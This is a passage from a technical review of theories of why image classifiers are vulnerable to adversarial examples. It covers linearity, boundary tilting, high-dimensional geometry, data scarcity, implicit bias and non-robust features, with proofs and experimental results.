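Under the linear view, the direction of a perturbation matters more than the exact point it reaches. Any perturbation with a positive dot product with the gradient raises the loss, and a large enough ε then causes a mistake. This could explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, which tiny, isolated pockets of adversarial images would not. Goodfellow and colleagues increased ε along the FGSM direction for a handwritten 4 and tracked a maxout network's scores. The scores moved in a few straight segments,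 and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε.

Networks fooled by the same adversarial example also tend to give it the same wrong label. To explain this, the paper proposes that all networks trained by current methods resemble the linear classifier that the same training set would produce. Linear classifiers trained on different samples of the same data have similar weights because learning generalises. If so, networks trained on separate halves of MNIST, as in the 2013 transfer experiments, would be vulnerable to perturbations in much the same directions.

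Goodfellow and colleagues tested this view by making adversarial examples for a deep maxout network and giving them to a softmax classifier, which is linear, and an RBF network. When both models being compared were wrong, the softmax classifier chose the same wrong digit as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time. The RBF network agreed with the softmax classifier 53.6% of the time, which the researchers took as a sign that the RBF network also behaves partly like a linear model.

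They acknowledged that some of the maxout network's errors, including some that other models share, fall outside this explanation. I would not conclude more from the 84.6% figure than the experiment's design supports.

The test used FGSM examples, which come from a linear approximation, and all three models were trained on the same digits. The models could also agree because they respond to the same patterns in the data, which is a later explanation of transfer.

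Goodfellow and colleagues also found evidence against two rival explanations. One was that a generative model would resist adversarial examples because it learns what real digits look like. They tested a generative model that also classifies digits, and FGSM at ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 0.88% to 97.5%. They concede that some other kind of generative training might still help. The other explanation was that each network has its own quirks, which would average out over many networks. Averaging seems to offer little protection, however, since an ensemble of twelve maxout networks, trained from different random seeds, had an error rate of 91.1% when the attack targeted the whole ensemble and 87.9% when it targeted a single member.

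### The tilt of the boundary

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, accept that linear classifiers can have adversarial examples but deny that linearity and high dimension are sufficient to produce them. They argue that the change in the score, εmn, matters only relative to the score itself. The score $w^\top x$ is also a sum of $n$ terms, and they argue that it grows with $n$ too, so the ratio stays constant. In the earlier example of a photograph with 150,528 values, if each value has a typical size of 1 and the same sign as its weight, the score is about 1,505, and a change of 10.5 is only 0.7% of it.

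One test of the objection enlarged MNIST digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, which multiplies the number of input dimensions by about 51. A linear support vector machine separated 3s from 7s with a 2.7% error rate at both sizes. Making it misclassify 99% of the digits required an $\ell_2$ distance of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. That is a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the extra dimensions did not make the attack easier.

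They also constructed a linear problem without adversarial examples. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half. The right half is black in one class and white in the other. A support vector machine trained on 5,000 images of each class ignores the left half and weights the right half evenly. The most direct way for an attacker to reach the decision boundary is to turn the whole right half grey, and a person would also place the resulting image between the two classes. The classifier is linear and has 10,000 inputs, but a small change can't fool it.

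Tanay and Griffin's own explanation starts from the fact that real images fill only a small part of the space of possible images and hardly vary at all in some directions. A decision boundary can tilt in such a direction, coming closer to all the real images while almost all of them stay on the correct side.

If two classes are centred at −1 and +1 on a horizontal axis, with almost no vertical spread, a vertical boundary through the middle lies at distance 1 from each centre. Tilting the boundary by an angle $\theta$ keeps it between the classes but reduces its distance from each centre to $\cos\theta$. Tanay and Griffin give an example with normally distributed data whose standard deviation is 1 in one direction and 0.001 in the other. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes the label of only 0.2% of the data. By the formula above, it also reduces the boundary's distance from the class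 centres to about a sixth of what it was.

A classifier's tilt is the angle between its boundary and that of a reference classifier, which assigns each image to the class with the nearer average image. On the 3s and 7s, a strongly regularised support vector machine (one with a heavy penalty on large weights) had a tilt of only about 4°. The perturbations that fooled it were plainly visible and looked like the difference between an average 3 and an average 7. With very weak regularisation, the tilt rose to about 83°. The classifier then fitted the training digits almost perfectly but did worse on new ones, and faint, noise-like changes similar to those that fool GoogLeNet could fool it.

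So a linear classifier can have weak or strong adversarial examples on the same data, and the εmn formula alone does not predict which, which is the best part of the objection. Tanay and Griffin's claim that deep networks suffer from a nonlinear version of the same overfitting is a hypothesis, because their mathematics and experiments cover only linear classifiers. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends the idea to deep networks and conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt. Overfitting also does not easily explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If networks fit the accidents of different training sets, there is little reason to expect their boundaries to tilt the same way, unless shared low-variance directions determine the tilt.

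### The reply from random weights

The strongest reply corrects the original argument before defending it. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, point out that typical weights shrink as the number of inputs grows. Before training, standard practice draws each weight at random with a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs, so that signals keep roughly the same strength from layer to layer. For a single unit with $n$ inputs, a typical weight is then about $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the attacker's best change is about

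$$\varepsilon \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \cdot n = \varepsilon\sqrt{n}$$

With random weights, the score does not grow with the number of inputs. The weights have no relation to the image, so the terms of $w^\top x$ mostly cancel and leave a score of about 1 if the inputs have a typical size of 1. For the photograph with 150,528 values and ε = 0.007, the attacker can move that score by about 2.7. The ratio of the attacker's change to the score grows as $\sqrt{n}$. Tanay and Griffin's constant ratio holds when the weights match the image like a template, as theirs did for the 3s and 7s.

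Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove this growth for untrained fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks, almost regardless of architecture. Other proofs concern how close to linear such networks are. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) shows that in most random networks whose layers get narrower, most inputs have an adversarial perturbation about $1/\sqrt{n}$ times the size of the input, where $n$ is the input dimension. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) proves that one gradient step is enough to find such a perturbation in two-layer networks. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extends the result to deeper networks of fixed depth and a wide range of layer widths.

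Their proof follows the linear argument closely. They scale the input to length $\sqrt{n}$. With high probability, the output $f(x)$ is then no larger than some constant, the gradient is no smaller than another, and the gradient hardly changes within a large ball around the input. A step of length about $|f(x)|/\|\nabla f(x)\|$ along the gradient therefore flips the sign of the output, and that length is tiny compared with $\sqrt{n}$. The result needs a limit on depth, because if the depth grows fast enough with the number of inputs, a random network computes almost the same output for every input and has no adversarial examples. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay this close to linear.

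Training could in principle turn random weights into templates and so remove the problem. To test this, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, which added no information. They trained convolutional networks with equal numbers of weights at each size, and accuracy was the same at every size. Even after ordinary training, the sum of the gradient's absolute values grew in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, and the networks became easier to fool as the images got larger. They found the same dependence when they instead shrank real photographs of 256 by 256 pixels.

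Tanay and Griffin had enlarged their digits similarly and found no effect. The results probably differ because their regularised support vector machine has one best solution wherever training starts, while a deep network keeps traces of its random starting weights. Training with PGD weakened the dependence on image size and, when strong enough, removed it. High dimension and near-linearity therefore leave a standard network vulnerable by default, and ordinary training does not fix this, but neither property makes the vulnerability inevitable.

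Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also noticed that during training, gradients shrank on the training images but grew on test images, and that the gap widened with $\sqrt{n}$. They suggest that away from its training examples, a network may fall back towards the gradients it had before training. If so, overfitting would also play a role in the linear account.

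## The view that high dimension, scarce data or training leaves errors close by

The linear view holds that a perturbation works because many small changes add up in the score. Another group of explanations holds that even a very accurate classifier makes some mistakes, and that almost every image lies close to one that the classifier gets wrong. The perturbation that leads to this mistake need not carry any information about the classes. Researchers have traced these nearby mistakes to the geometry of high-dimensional space, a shortage of training examples, and the way gradient descent chooses among the many networks that fit the same data.

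### Two concentric spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) built a problem simple enough to analyse exactly. Each example is a point in $n$-dimensional space. The points of one class are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1, and those of the other over a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. A classifier can separate the two classes perfectly and robustly by checking whether a point is more than 1.15 from the centre.

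They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million such points in 500 dimensions. It made no mistakes on 20 million new points. They then attacked it with a version of PGD that returns the point to its own sphere after every step, so the altered point still belongs to its class. The nearest mistake was on average 0.18 away from a random point on the inner sphere. Among 10,000 random points on that sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart. In fewer than 100 dimensions the attack found no mistakes, though this does not prove that none existed.

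Gilmer and colleagues explain the result with a theorem. Let $E$ be the set of points on the inner sphere that a model gets wrong, $d(E)$ the average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest point of $E$, and $p$ the model's accuracy there. Then

$$d(E) \le O\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a share $p$ of a normal distribution lies. The theorem assumes that the data cover the sphere evenly and that $p$ is at least one half but less than 1. It assumes nothing about the model. The proof is a sketch that uses a normal approximation, which improves as $n$ grows.

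The argument rests on an isoperimetric inequality, a statement about which shapes of a given size grow least when a border of fixed width is added. In the plane, that shape is a disc. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains that for normally distributed data it is a half-space. On a sphere it is a cap, a round region centred on a pole. Errors on a sphere are therefore farthest from the other points when they form a single cap.

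In high dimension, errors lie close to most points even when they form a cap. In 500 dimensions, a single coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere typically has a size of $1/\sqrt{500}$, about 0.045, so nearly all points lie close to the equator. A cap covering 1% of the surface starts at a height of about 0.10, which is 2.33 times that typical size, and the average distance from a random point to the cap is also roughly 0.10. Doubling that distance would require cutting the model's error rate from 1% to less than two in a million.

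The networks that Gilmer and colleagues trained, including one with eight layers and 29 million weights, came close to this limit. Their errors were about as far away as their error rates allowed, so it is hard to blame a flaw in one architecture for how close the errors were.

A simpler network helps to explain why the error rate is not zero, which the theorem leaves open. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, $\sum_i \alpha_i z_i^2 = 1$, where the $z_i$ are the coordinates of the input after a rotation. It classifies every point correctly if all 500 of the $\alpha_i$ lie between $1/1.3^2 \approx 0.59$ and 1. When Gilmer and colleagues trained it on a million points, it made no mistakes on 20 million test points, yet most of the $\alpha_i$ were outside this range (325 according to the text, 394 according to a figure caption). On the inner sphere, the sum is a weighted average of the $\alpha_i$.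 A typical point spreads its weight over all 500, so the wrong values cancel out, but an attacker shifts the weight onto the axes where $\alpha_i$ is too large.

With unlimited fresh data, the same network learned a perfect boundary. But when it started from a different perfect boundary, 1,000 steps of training brought adversarial examples back, because training lowered the average loss while the worst-case loss rose.

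*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) gives another way to learn a robust classifier for the spheres. The method links any two points whose distance is at most a threshold slightly above $\sqrt{2}$. Nearly all points on the inner sphere are about $\sqrt{2}$ from each other, so they form one dense cluster, while points on the outer sphere stay isolated. A small shift of the test point does not change which group it joins.

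### From spheres to photographs

Gilmer and colleagues need a model with some errors. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, prove a result that covers even a classifier without any. All classes now share the same space, the cube $[0,1]^n$ of possible images. A random image of class $c$ is then either misclassified or within $\ell_2$ distance ε of an image with another label, with probability at least

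$$1 - U_c\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

(The paper prints $2\pi$ in the exponent, but the inequality it starts from gives $\pi$.) The theorem has two main assumptions. The classifier must give the label $c$ to no more than half of the cube, a condition that at most one class can fail. The density of the class must also have a finite maximum, $U_c$, which is 1 for images spread evenly over the cube and larger for images that crowd together.

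The proof follows from the same geometry. The region that the classifier does not label $c$ fills at least half the cube, so the points within ε of that region fill nearly all of the cube. Only the small remaining volume is safe. If the density of class $c$ never exceeds $U_c$, the probability that a point from the class falls in that volume is at most $U_c$ times its size.

The density assumption is much stronger than it looks. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 brightness values, and changing each by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ change of ε = 1.74. At that ε, the theorem guarantees nothing once $U_c$ exceeds about 146,000. A class spread evenly over a cube with sides of 0.99 instead of 1 already has a density of about 26 trillion. Real photographs are far more concentrated, because neighbouring pixels are usually similar.

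The theorem is also weak for the $\ell_\infty$ budgets that most experiments use. A limit of ε on every pixel allows an $\ell_2$ change of up to $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$, but the theorem guarantees no more than it would for an $\ell_2$ change of ε. Shafahi and colleagues show that this guarantee is close to the best possible on the cube. They also note that a classifier could escape the theorem by answering "don't know" on most of the cube, though an attacker could then push images into that region.

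Shafahi and colleagues tested the effect of dimension by enlarging MNIST digits, replacing each pixel with a square block of identical pixels. They prove that doubling an image's width and height exactly doubles the $\ell_2$ perturbation that the best possible classifier can withstand, which leaves the change per pixel the same. Adversarially trained networks followed this pattern. Ordinary networks became much easier to fool at the larger sizes, so the weakness came from their training, as it did in Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' experiments with enlarged CIFAR-10 images. When Shafahi and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 with digits enlarged to almost the same number of dimensions, CIFAR-10 was far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. They conclude that the complexity of the images matters more than their dimension, and that the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable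 is not well defined unless the perturbation budget, distance measure and data distribution are specified.

On MNIST, geometry does not fully explain why a network's mistakes lie so close to the digits, because a similar error rate is possible with mistakes much further away. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a half-space that contains 1% of the digits, and the average $\ell_2$ distance from a digit to it is 6.59. An ordinary convolutional network that misclassified 0.7% of the digits had mistakes only 1.3 away on average.

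The most systematic check on photographs comes from Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. They shrank high-resolution pictures to several smaller sizes, which changed the dimension but kept the content the same. As resolution rose, the share of the space that each class occupied shrank exponentially, which undermines the assumption of bounded density. They cite a theorem by Pal and colleagues that such shrinkage is necessary but not sufficient for a robust classifier to exist. Attacks still became easier as resolution rose, even on networks built for robustness. They leave open whether the data or the networks' design is responsible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, also concludes that high-dimensional geometry probably does not explain practical adversarial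 examples by itself.

A proof can also apply isoperimetry to the networks instead of the data. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) uses an inequality on the group of rotations to prove that untrained convolutional ReLU networks of any fixed depth have adversarial examples. The proof makes no assumptions about photographs, but it does not cover trained networks, and neither do the earlier proofs for random networks.

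A theorem that covers every classifier also covers human vision, yet people recognise most adversarial images without trouble. A limit that applies equally to people and networks can't explain why only the networks fail. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) raise this objection in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* against a related theorem by Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, whose bounds also apply to human vision. The same objection applies to the cube theorem. One could reply that the limit concerns larger perturbations, which might fool people too, but then it would not explain why small ones fool networks.

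### One example for accuracy, many for robustness

Schmidt and colleagues blame the amount of training data. In their model, each example has $d$ values and a label $y$ of +1 or −1, and

$$x = y\,\theta^* + \sigma g$$

The vector $\theta^*$ is the unknown centre of the positive class and has length $\sqrt{d}$, so its entries have a typical size of 1. The vector $g$ is standard normal noise. The noise level σ may be as large as a constant times $d^{1/4}$, so in high dimension the noise in each entry can be much larger than the signal.

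A single labelled example is still enough for an accurate classifier. The classifier can use $w = yx$ as its weights and classify new inputs by the sign of $w^\top x$. If $d$ is 10,000, every entry of $\theta^*$ is +1 or −1, and σ is 5, the signal adds up over all the values and contributes 10,000 to the score for the correct class. The noise mostly cancels and typically moves the score by about 2,600, so mistakes are very rare.

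As in the linear argument, an attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of ε can lower the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. These weights are mostly noise copied from the one training example, and their average size is about 4.1. With ε = 0.25, the attacker can lower the score by about 10,200, which is more than the whole signal.

The remedy is to average more examples. With $n$ of them, the noise in each weight falls to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, and the attacker's gain from it is about $\varepsilon d\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. This stays below the signal $d$ only if $n$ is larger than about $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$, and because σ² is on the order of $\sqrt{d}$,

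$$n \gtrsim \varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

In the example, averaging 25 training examples reduces the attacker's gain from 10,200 to about 2,900.

This calculation concerns one simple classifier, but Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning method can do much better. They draw $\theta^*$ at random from a normal distribution. If $n$ is below a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$, every method has an expected robust error close to one half, however much computing power it uses. In outline, the learner uses the data to form a best estimate $\bar z$ of the centre of the positive class. Given the data, new positive examples are normally distributed around $\bar z$ and new negative ones around $-\bar z$, with the same spread. When there are few examples, every entry of $\bar z$ is smaller than ε. The attacker can then subtract $\bar z$ from positive examples and add it to negative ones,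 which centres both classes on zero and makes them indistinguishable.

The size of the gap depends on the data. Schmidt and colleagues also study a model in which every value is +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need on the order of $\sqrt{d}$ examples to be robust at the relevant perturbation sizes, but a classifier that first rounds each value back to +1 or −1 needs only one example, because rounding erases any change smaller than 1. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding a similar thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of training examples a network needed to be robust. On CIFAR-10, the layer made no significant difference.

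Their experiments with real images fit the theory but don't show that photographs follow the $\sqrt{d}$ rule. An adversarially trained network fitted the CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly under attack, but its robust accuracy on test images was only 47%, compared with about 87% on clean ones. On SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 house-number images, clean accuracy stopped improving after far fewer training examples than robust accuracy did. People may do better than networks because they have learned from many more examples, but this is a guess.

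### How gradient descent can choose the fragile network

More data would not be enough if training produced non-robust networks even when robust ones fit the data equally well. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) prove in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that this can happen with ReLU networks that have one hidden layer.

Their proof uses an earlier result on implicit bias, the tendency of a training method to prefer some solutions although nothing in the loss function asks for them. Suppose gradient descent takes infinitely small steps on the logistic or exponential loss and comes to classify all $m$ training examples correctly. The direction of the weight vector then approaches a point that satisfies the first-order optimality conditions of

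$$\min_\theta \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\,f(x_i;\theta)\ge 1 \ \text{ for every } i$$

Training favours small weights that still give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. For a linear classifier, the smallest such weights also put the boundary as far as possible from the examples. In a network with a hidden layer, keeping the weights small can conflict with keeping the boundary far from the examples.

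Vardi and colleagues illustrate the conflict with $d$ training examples, each of which has a single non-zero value, $\sqrt{d}$, in a different position. Half are labelled positive and half negative. In one network, each hidden unit has a negative bias and responds to exactly one example, and an attacker needs a perturbation larger than $\sqrt{d}/2$ to change a label. A second network gives the same scores on all the examples with weights half as large and no biases, so the minimisation favours it. But each example now lies exactly at the activation threshold of the units that respond to other examples. A perturbation of size $2\sqrt{2}$ towards all the examples of the opposite class activates $d/2$ of these units together and flips the label. With $d$ = 10,000, an attacker needs a perturbation larger than 50 to change a label in the first network, but one of about 2.8 is enough in the second.

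The general theorem assumes that the training examples have length $\sqrt{d}$ and are nearly at right angles to each other, that each class holds a fixed share of them, and that there are fewer examples than dimensions. It concerns attacks on the training examples themselves. Under these conditions, the same perturbation, a multiple of $\sum_i y_i x_i$, works on every example, with only its sign differing between the classes. Its size is at most on the order of $\sqrt{d/m}$. In experiments on random data, the perturbation also worked when there were many more examples than dimensions, and networks with 100 hidden units needed a perturbation of nearly the same size as those with 8,000.

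In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) remove two of these limits, since the training set may be much larger than $d$ and the result covers new test examples. Their data form $k$ clusters whose centres are nearly at right angles. They prove that the trained network is accurate on new examples, and that a robust network exists which withstands any perturbation smaller than $\sqrt{d}/8$. Yet the trained network can be fooled by a perturbation on the order of $\sqrt{d/k}$, which is far smaller when there are many clusters. If the clusters are tight, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example is also robust on the same data. Because robust solutions exist and a simple method finds one, neither geometry nor a shortage of data explains the trained network's errors here.

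These theorems cover only ordinary training. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) proves a similar result for adversarial training with an $\ell_\infty$ budget, where gradient descent moves towards the direction with the largest robust margin. That result is for logistic regression, a linear model, so it doesn't show which solution adversarial training reaches in a deep network.

### Black and white squares

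Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, gives an example with a standard deep network. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 image and is either all white (+1) or all black (−1), with random noise of up to 0.1 added to every value. Ten percent of the labels are wrong.

A simple robust classifier adds up all the values and answers "white" if the sum is positive. Every value in a white image is at least 0.9, so no change smaller than 0.9 per value can make the sum negative. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network with 18 layers, on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 was then enough to flip its answer on almost all test images.

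The network was robust after one pass through the data, when it had learned only the difference between white and black. It then had to fit about 1,000 wrong labels. A mislabelled white square differs from a correctly labelled one by no more than 0.2 in any value, so the network's score has to change sign within that distance, in thousands of places. Nakkiran argues that this makes the score change steeply around test images as well. The effect requires both wrong labels and pixel noise. Without pixel noise, all white squares would be identical and no network could fit two different labels to them.

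The squares contain no subtle pattern that predicts the class and that a small change could reverse, so they show that overfitting alone can cause adversarial examples, much as Tanay and Griffin argued with tilted boundaries. The example does not show how much overfitting contributes on real photographs. Ilyas and colleagues, who hold that perturbations exploit real patterns in the data, accept the example in a published reply but argue that eliminating such overfitting would still leave other adversarial examples.

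### Why would two networks share their errors?

The 2013 experiments showed that perturbations made for one network often fool another trained on different images. Gilmer and colleagues' theorem about spheres does not predict this, because it gives no reason for two networks' errors to fall in the same places. Suppose two networks each misclassify 1% of the inner sphere in 500 dimensions, and their errors lie in caps around unrelated poles. A step of 0.10 towards the first network's cap would typically move a point only about 0.005 towards or away from the second's, so the second network's error rate would stay close to 1%. Overfitting to random labels also gives no reason for the errors to coincide when two networks learn from different examples. Nakkiran made perturbations for real images that rarely transfer, so some adversarial examples do seem to be specific to one network.

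The accounts based on data and training do better. In the model of Schmidt and colleagues, the same shift $\bar z$ fools every learner trained on the same examples. In the theorem of Frei and colleagues, a single perturbation, which depends only on the cluster centres, fools every network that training could produce.

These perturbations do, however, carry information about the classes. The shift $\bar z$ is the best available estimate of where the positive class lies. Frei and colleagues perturb the input by a multiple of the sum of all cluster centres, each multiplied by its label, and they prove that a linear classifier with this sum as its weights labels almost every example correctly. When these explanations predict transfer, the attacker is moving the input along a direction that separates the classes.

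## The view that perturbations exploit real patterns in the data

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute adversarial examples to faint patterns in ordinary photographs that predict the label both in the training set and in new images. Networks learn these patterns because doing so raises their accuracy. An attacker who reverses the patterns changes the network's answer, but a person sees the same picture because people don't rely on them.

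### Useful features and robust features

The definitions are for two classes, with $y$ equal to +1 or −1. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, shifted and scaled so that it has mean zero and variance one over the data. It could measure how furry the picture looks, or it could be a weighted sum of pixels that means nothing to a person. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if it correlates with the label:

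$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\,y\cdot f(x)\,\right]\ge\rho$$

It is γ-robustly useful if a correlation of at least γ survives the worst perturbation in the allowed set $\Delta(x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\,\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\,\right]\ge\gamma$$

A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition for some ρ clearly above zero but does not meet the second for any γ ≥ 0, so an attacker can make its correlation with the label negative.

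For a linear feature $f(x)=a^\top x/\|a\|_\Sigma$, Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, works out the second quantity exactly:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,y f(x)\,\right]-\varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}$$

Here $\|a\|_\Sigma$ is the standard deviation of the weighted sum $a^\top x$ over the data, and $\|a\|_*$ is the most that a perturbation of size 1 can change that sum. A small perturbation can therefore reverse a weighted sum that hardly varies between real images.

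Ordinary training has no reason to avoid such features. In the framework of Ilyas and colleagues, a classifier adds up its features with weights $w_f$ and a constant $b$, and answers with the sign of the sum. The simplest loss is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\,y\cdot\Big(b+\sum_f w_f f(x)\Big)\right]$$

This loss depends only on how well the weighted features correlate with the label. It ignores what happens after a perturbation and whether a person could recognise the pattern, so ears and a tail have no advantage over an equally predictive texture. Adversarial training computes the loss on perturbed images, so relying on a feature that the attacker can reverse increases the loss.

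### Ten thousand weak clues

The definitions build on a model from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). Suppose an input has 10,000 weak features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $0.02y$ and variance 1. The sign of any one feature matches the label only 50.8% of the time. Averaging all of them leaves the mean at $0.02y$ but reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.01, so the average typically lies two standard deviations on the correct side of zero. Its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time.

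If an attacker moves every feature by 0.04 against the label, the mean of the average becomes $-0.02y$ and accuracy falls to 2.3%, even though the shift is small compared with each feature's natural spread of 1. The average, scaled to unit variance, has a usefulness of 0.89 before the attack and −0.89 after it. With a budget of 0.01, its usefulness would still be 0.45, so whether a feature is robust depends on the attacker's budget.

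Tsipras and colleagues add one strong feature, which is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. A classifier that uses only this feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack. The most accurate classifier combines it with the weak features and reaches about 99%, but the attack reduces that to about 10%. They prove that if the attacker can shift each weak feature by twice its mean, any classifier with error rate $e$ on clean inputs has a robust accuracy of at most $19e$, so 99% clean accuracy allows at most 19% robust accuracy. More training data helps in the model of Schmidt and colleagues but not here, because the limit applies even to a classifier built from the true distribution.

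They found a similar pattern in linear classifiers for MNIST. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that correlated only weakly with the label, while adversarial training gave those pixels none. When they kept only the better-correlated pixels, ordinary training alone produced a robust classifier. Adding the weaker pixels back raised its accuracy and lowered its robustness.

### The robustified dataset

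Nobody can list the useful features of a photograph and delete the fragile ones, so Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network as a filter. They first trained a ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, adversarially on CIFAR-10. Its last layer is a linear classifier, and the outputs $g(x)$ of the layer before it are therefore the features that the network uses. For each training image $x$, they took another training image at random and changed it by gradient descent to solve

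$$\min_{x_r}\;\|g(x_r)-g(x)\|_2$$

After 1,000 steps, the robust network represented $x_r$ and $x$ similarly, and the researchers gave $x_r$ the label of $x$. They started from a random image because anything left over from that image has no relation to the new label, so a model can't learn from it. This reasoning assumes that the optimisation doesn't change any features outside $g$.

They then trained new networks on these images in the ordinary way. The table compares the new networks' accuracy on the unmodified CIFAR-10 test set with that of other networks. The attacks use $\ell_2$ budgets.

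| Training method and data | Clean accuracy | Attacked, ε = 0.25 | Attacked, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, robustified images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, robustified images built from noise | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
| Ordinary, images filtered through a non-robust network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

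The last row is a control, a dataset that Ilyas and colleagues built by the same procedure but with an ordinary network as the filter. The robustness disappeared, so the procedure alone does not explain it. The results were the same when the new network had a different architecture from the filter, which suggests that the images do not simply encode the filter's weights. Attacks with up to 2,500 steps of PGD lowered the accuracy by no more than two percentage points.

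So the same training method can produce a fragile network or a partly robust one, depending on the data. This rules out any claim that gradient descent or a particular architecture leads to adversarial examples on every dataset. The theorem of Vardi and colleagues still holds, because it assumes a particular kind of data.

The robustness is limited, however. At ε = 0.25, the network trained on robustified images built from noise had a robust accuracy of 77% on its own training images, 62% on new robustified images and 48% on ordinary test images. The drop from 77% to 62% is due to overfitting, and the further drop to 48% is due to the difference between robustified and ordinary images. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a larger budget, the usual pixel limit of 8/255. Ordinary training on robustified images gave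 2.0% robust accuracy, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They attribute the gap to non-robust features that the filter failed to remove. If they are right, the assumption behind the construction holds only in part.

### The relabelling experiment

Taking features out of the data shows that the data matter. It does not show that the perturbations themselves contain useful patterns, and Ilyas and colleagues tested this separately:

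1. Train an ordinary network on clean images.
2. Choose a target class $t$ for each training image.
3. Run 100 steps of PGD to lower the network's loss for $t$, within an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. This allows a root-mean-square change of about 2.3 of the 255 brightness steps.
4. Label the perturbed image $t$.
5. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on clean images with their correct labels.

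To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) explain in *Discussion and Author Responses* that if perturbations exploited only the first network's quirks, the new network would learn to associate those quirks with the labels. It would then do no better than chance on clean images, where the quirks predict nothing.

The experiment has two versions. The target is a random class in one, and in the other it is always the class that follows the true one in a fixed list, so every cat in CIFAR-10 gets the label "deer". Ilyas and colleagues ran both versions on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes such as dogs, birds and insects. The $\ell_2$ budget for Restricted ImageNet was 3.

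| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. The new networks also did well on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, scoring 55% with random targets and 44% with fixed ones.

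The Restricted ImageNet figures need a different baseline, because dogs account for 118 of the 203 original classes. If the test images are spread evenly over those classes, a model that always predicted "dog" would score about 58%. But the new networks could not have learned to always predict "dog" from the label frequencies, because random targets make all nine labels about equally common and fixed targets give the pictures of dogs some other label. Still, the CIFAR-10 results are easier to interpret.

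### Why fixed targets are the harder test

With random targets, the visible content of a picture doesn't help predict its label. A cat is as likely to be labeled "ship" as "cat", so the new network has little to learn from except the perturbation. With fixed targets, the visible content predicts the training label perfectly, but a network that relied on it, for example by calling everything that looks like a cat "deer", would get every clean test image wrong. To do well on the test, the network has to learn from the faint deer-like pattern that the attack added, even though the visible content is a much more obvious clue.

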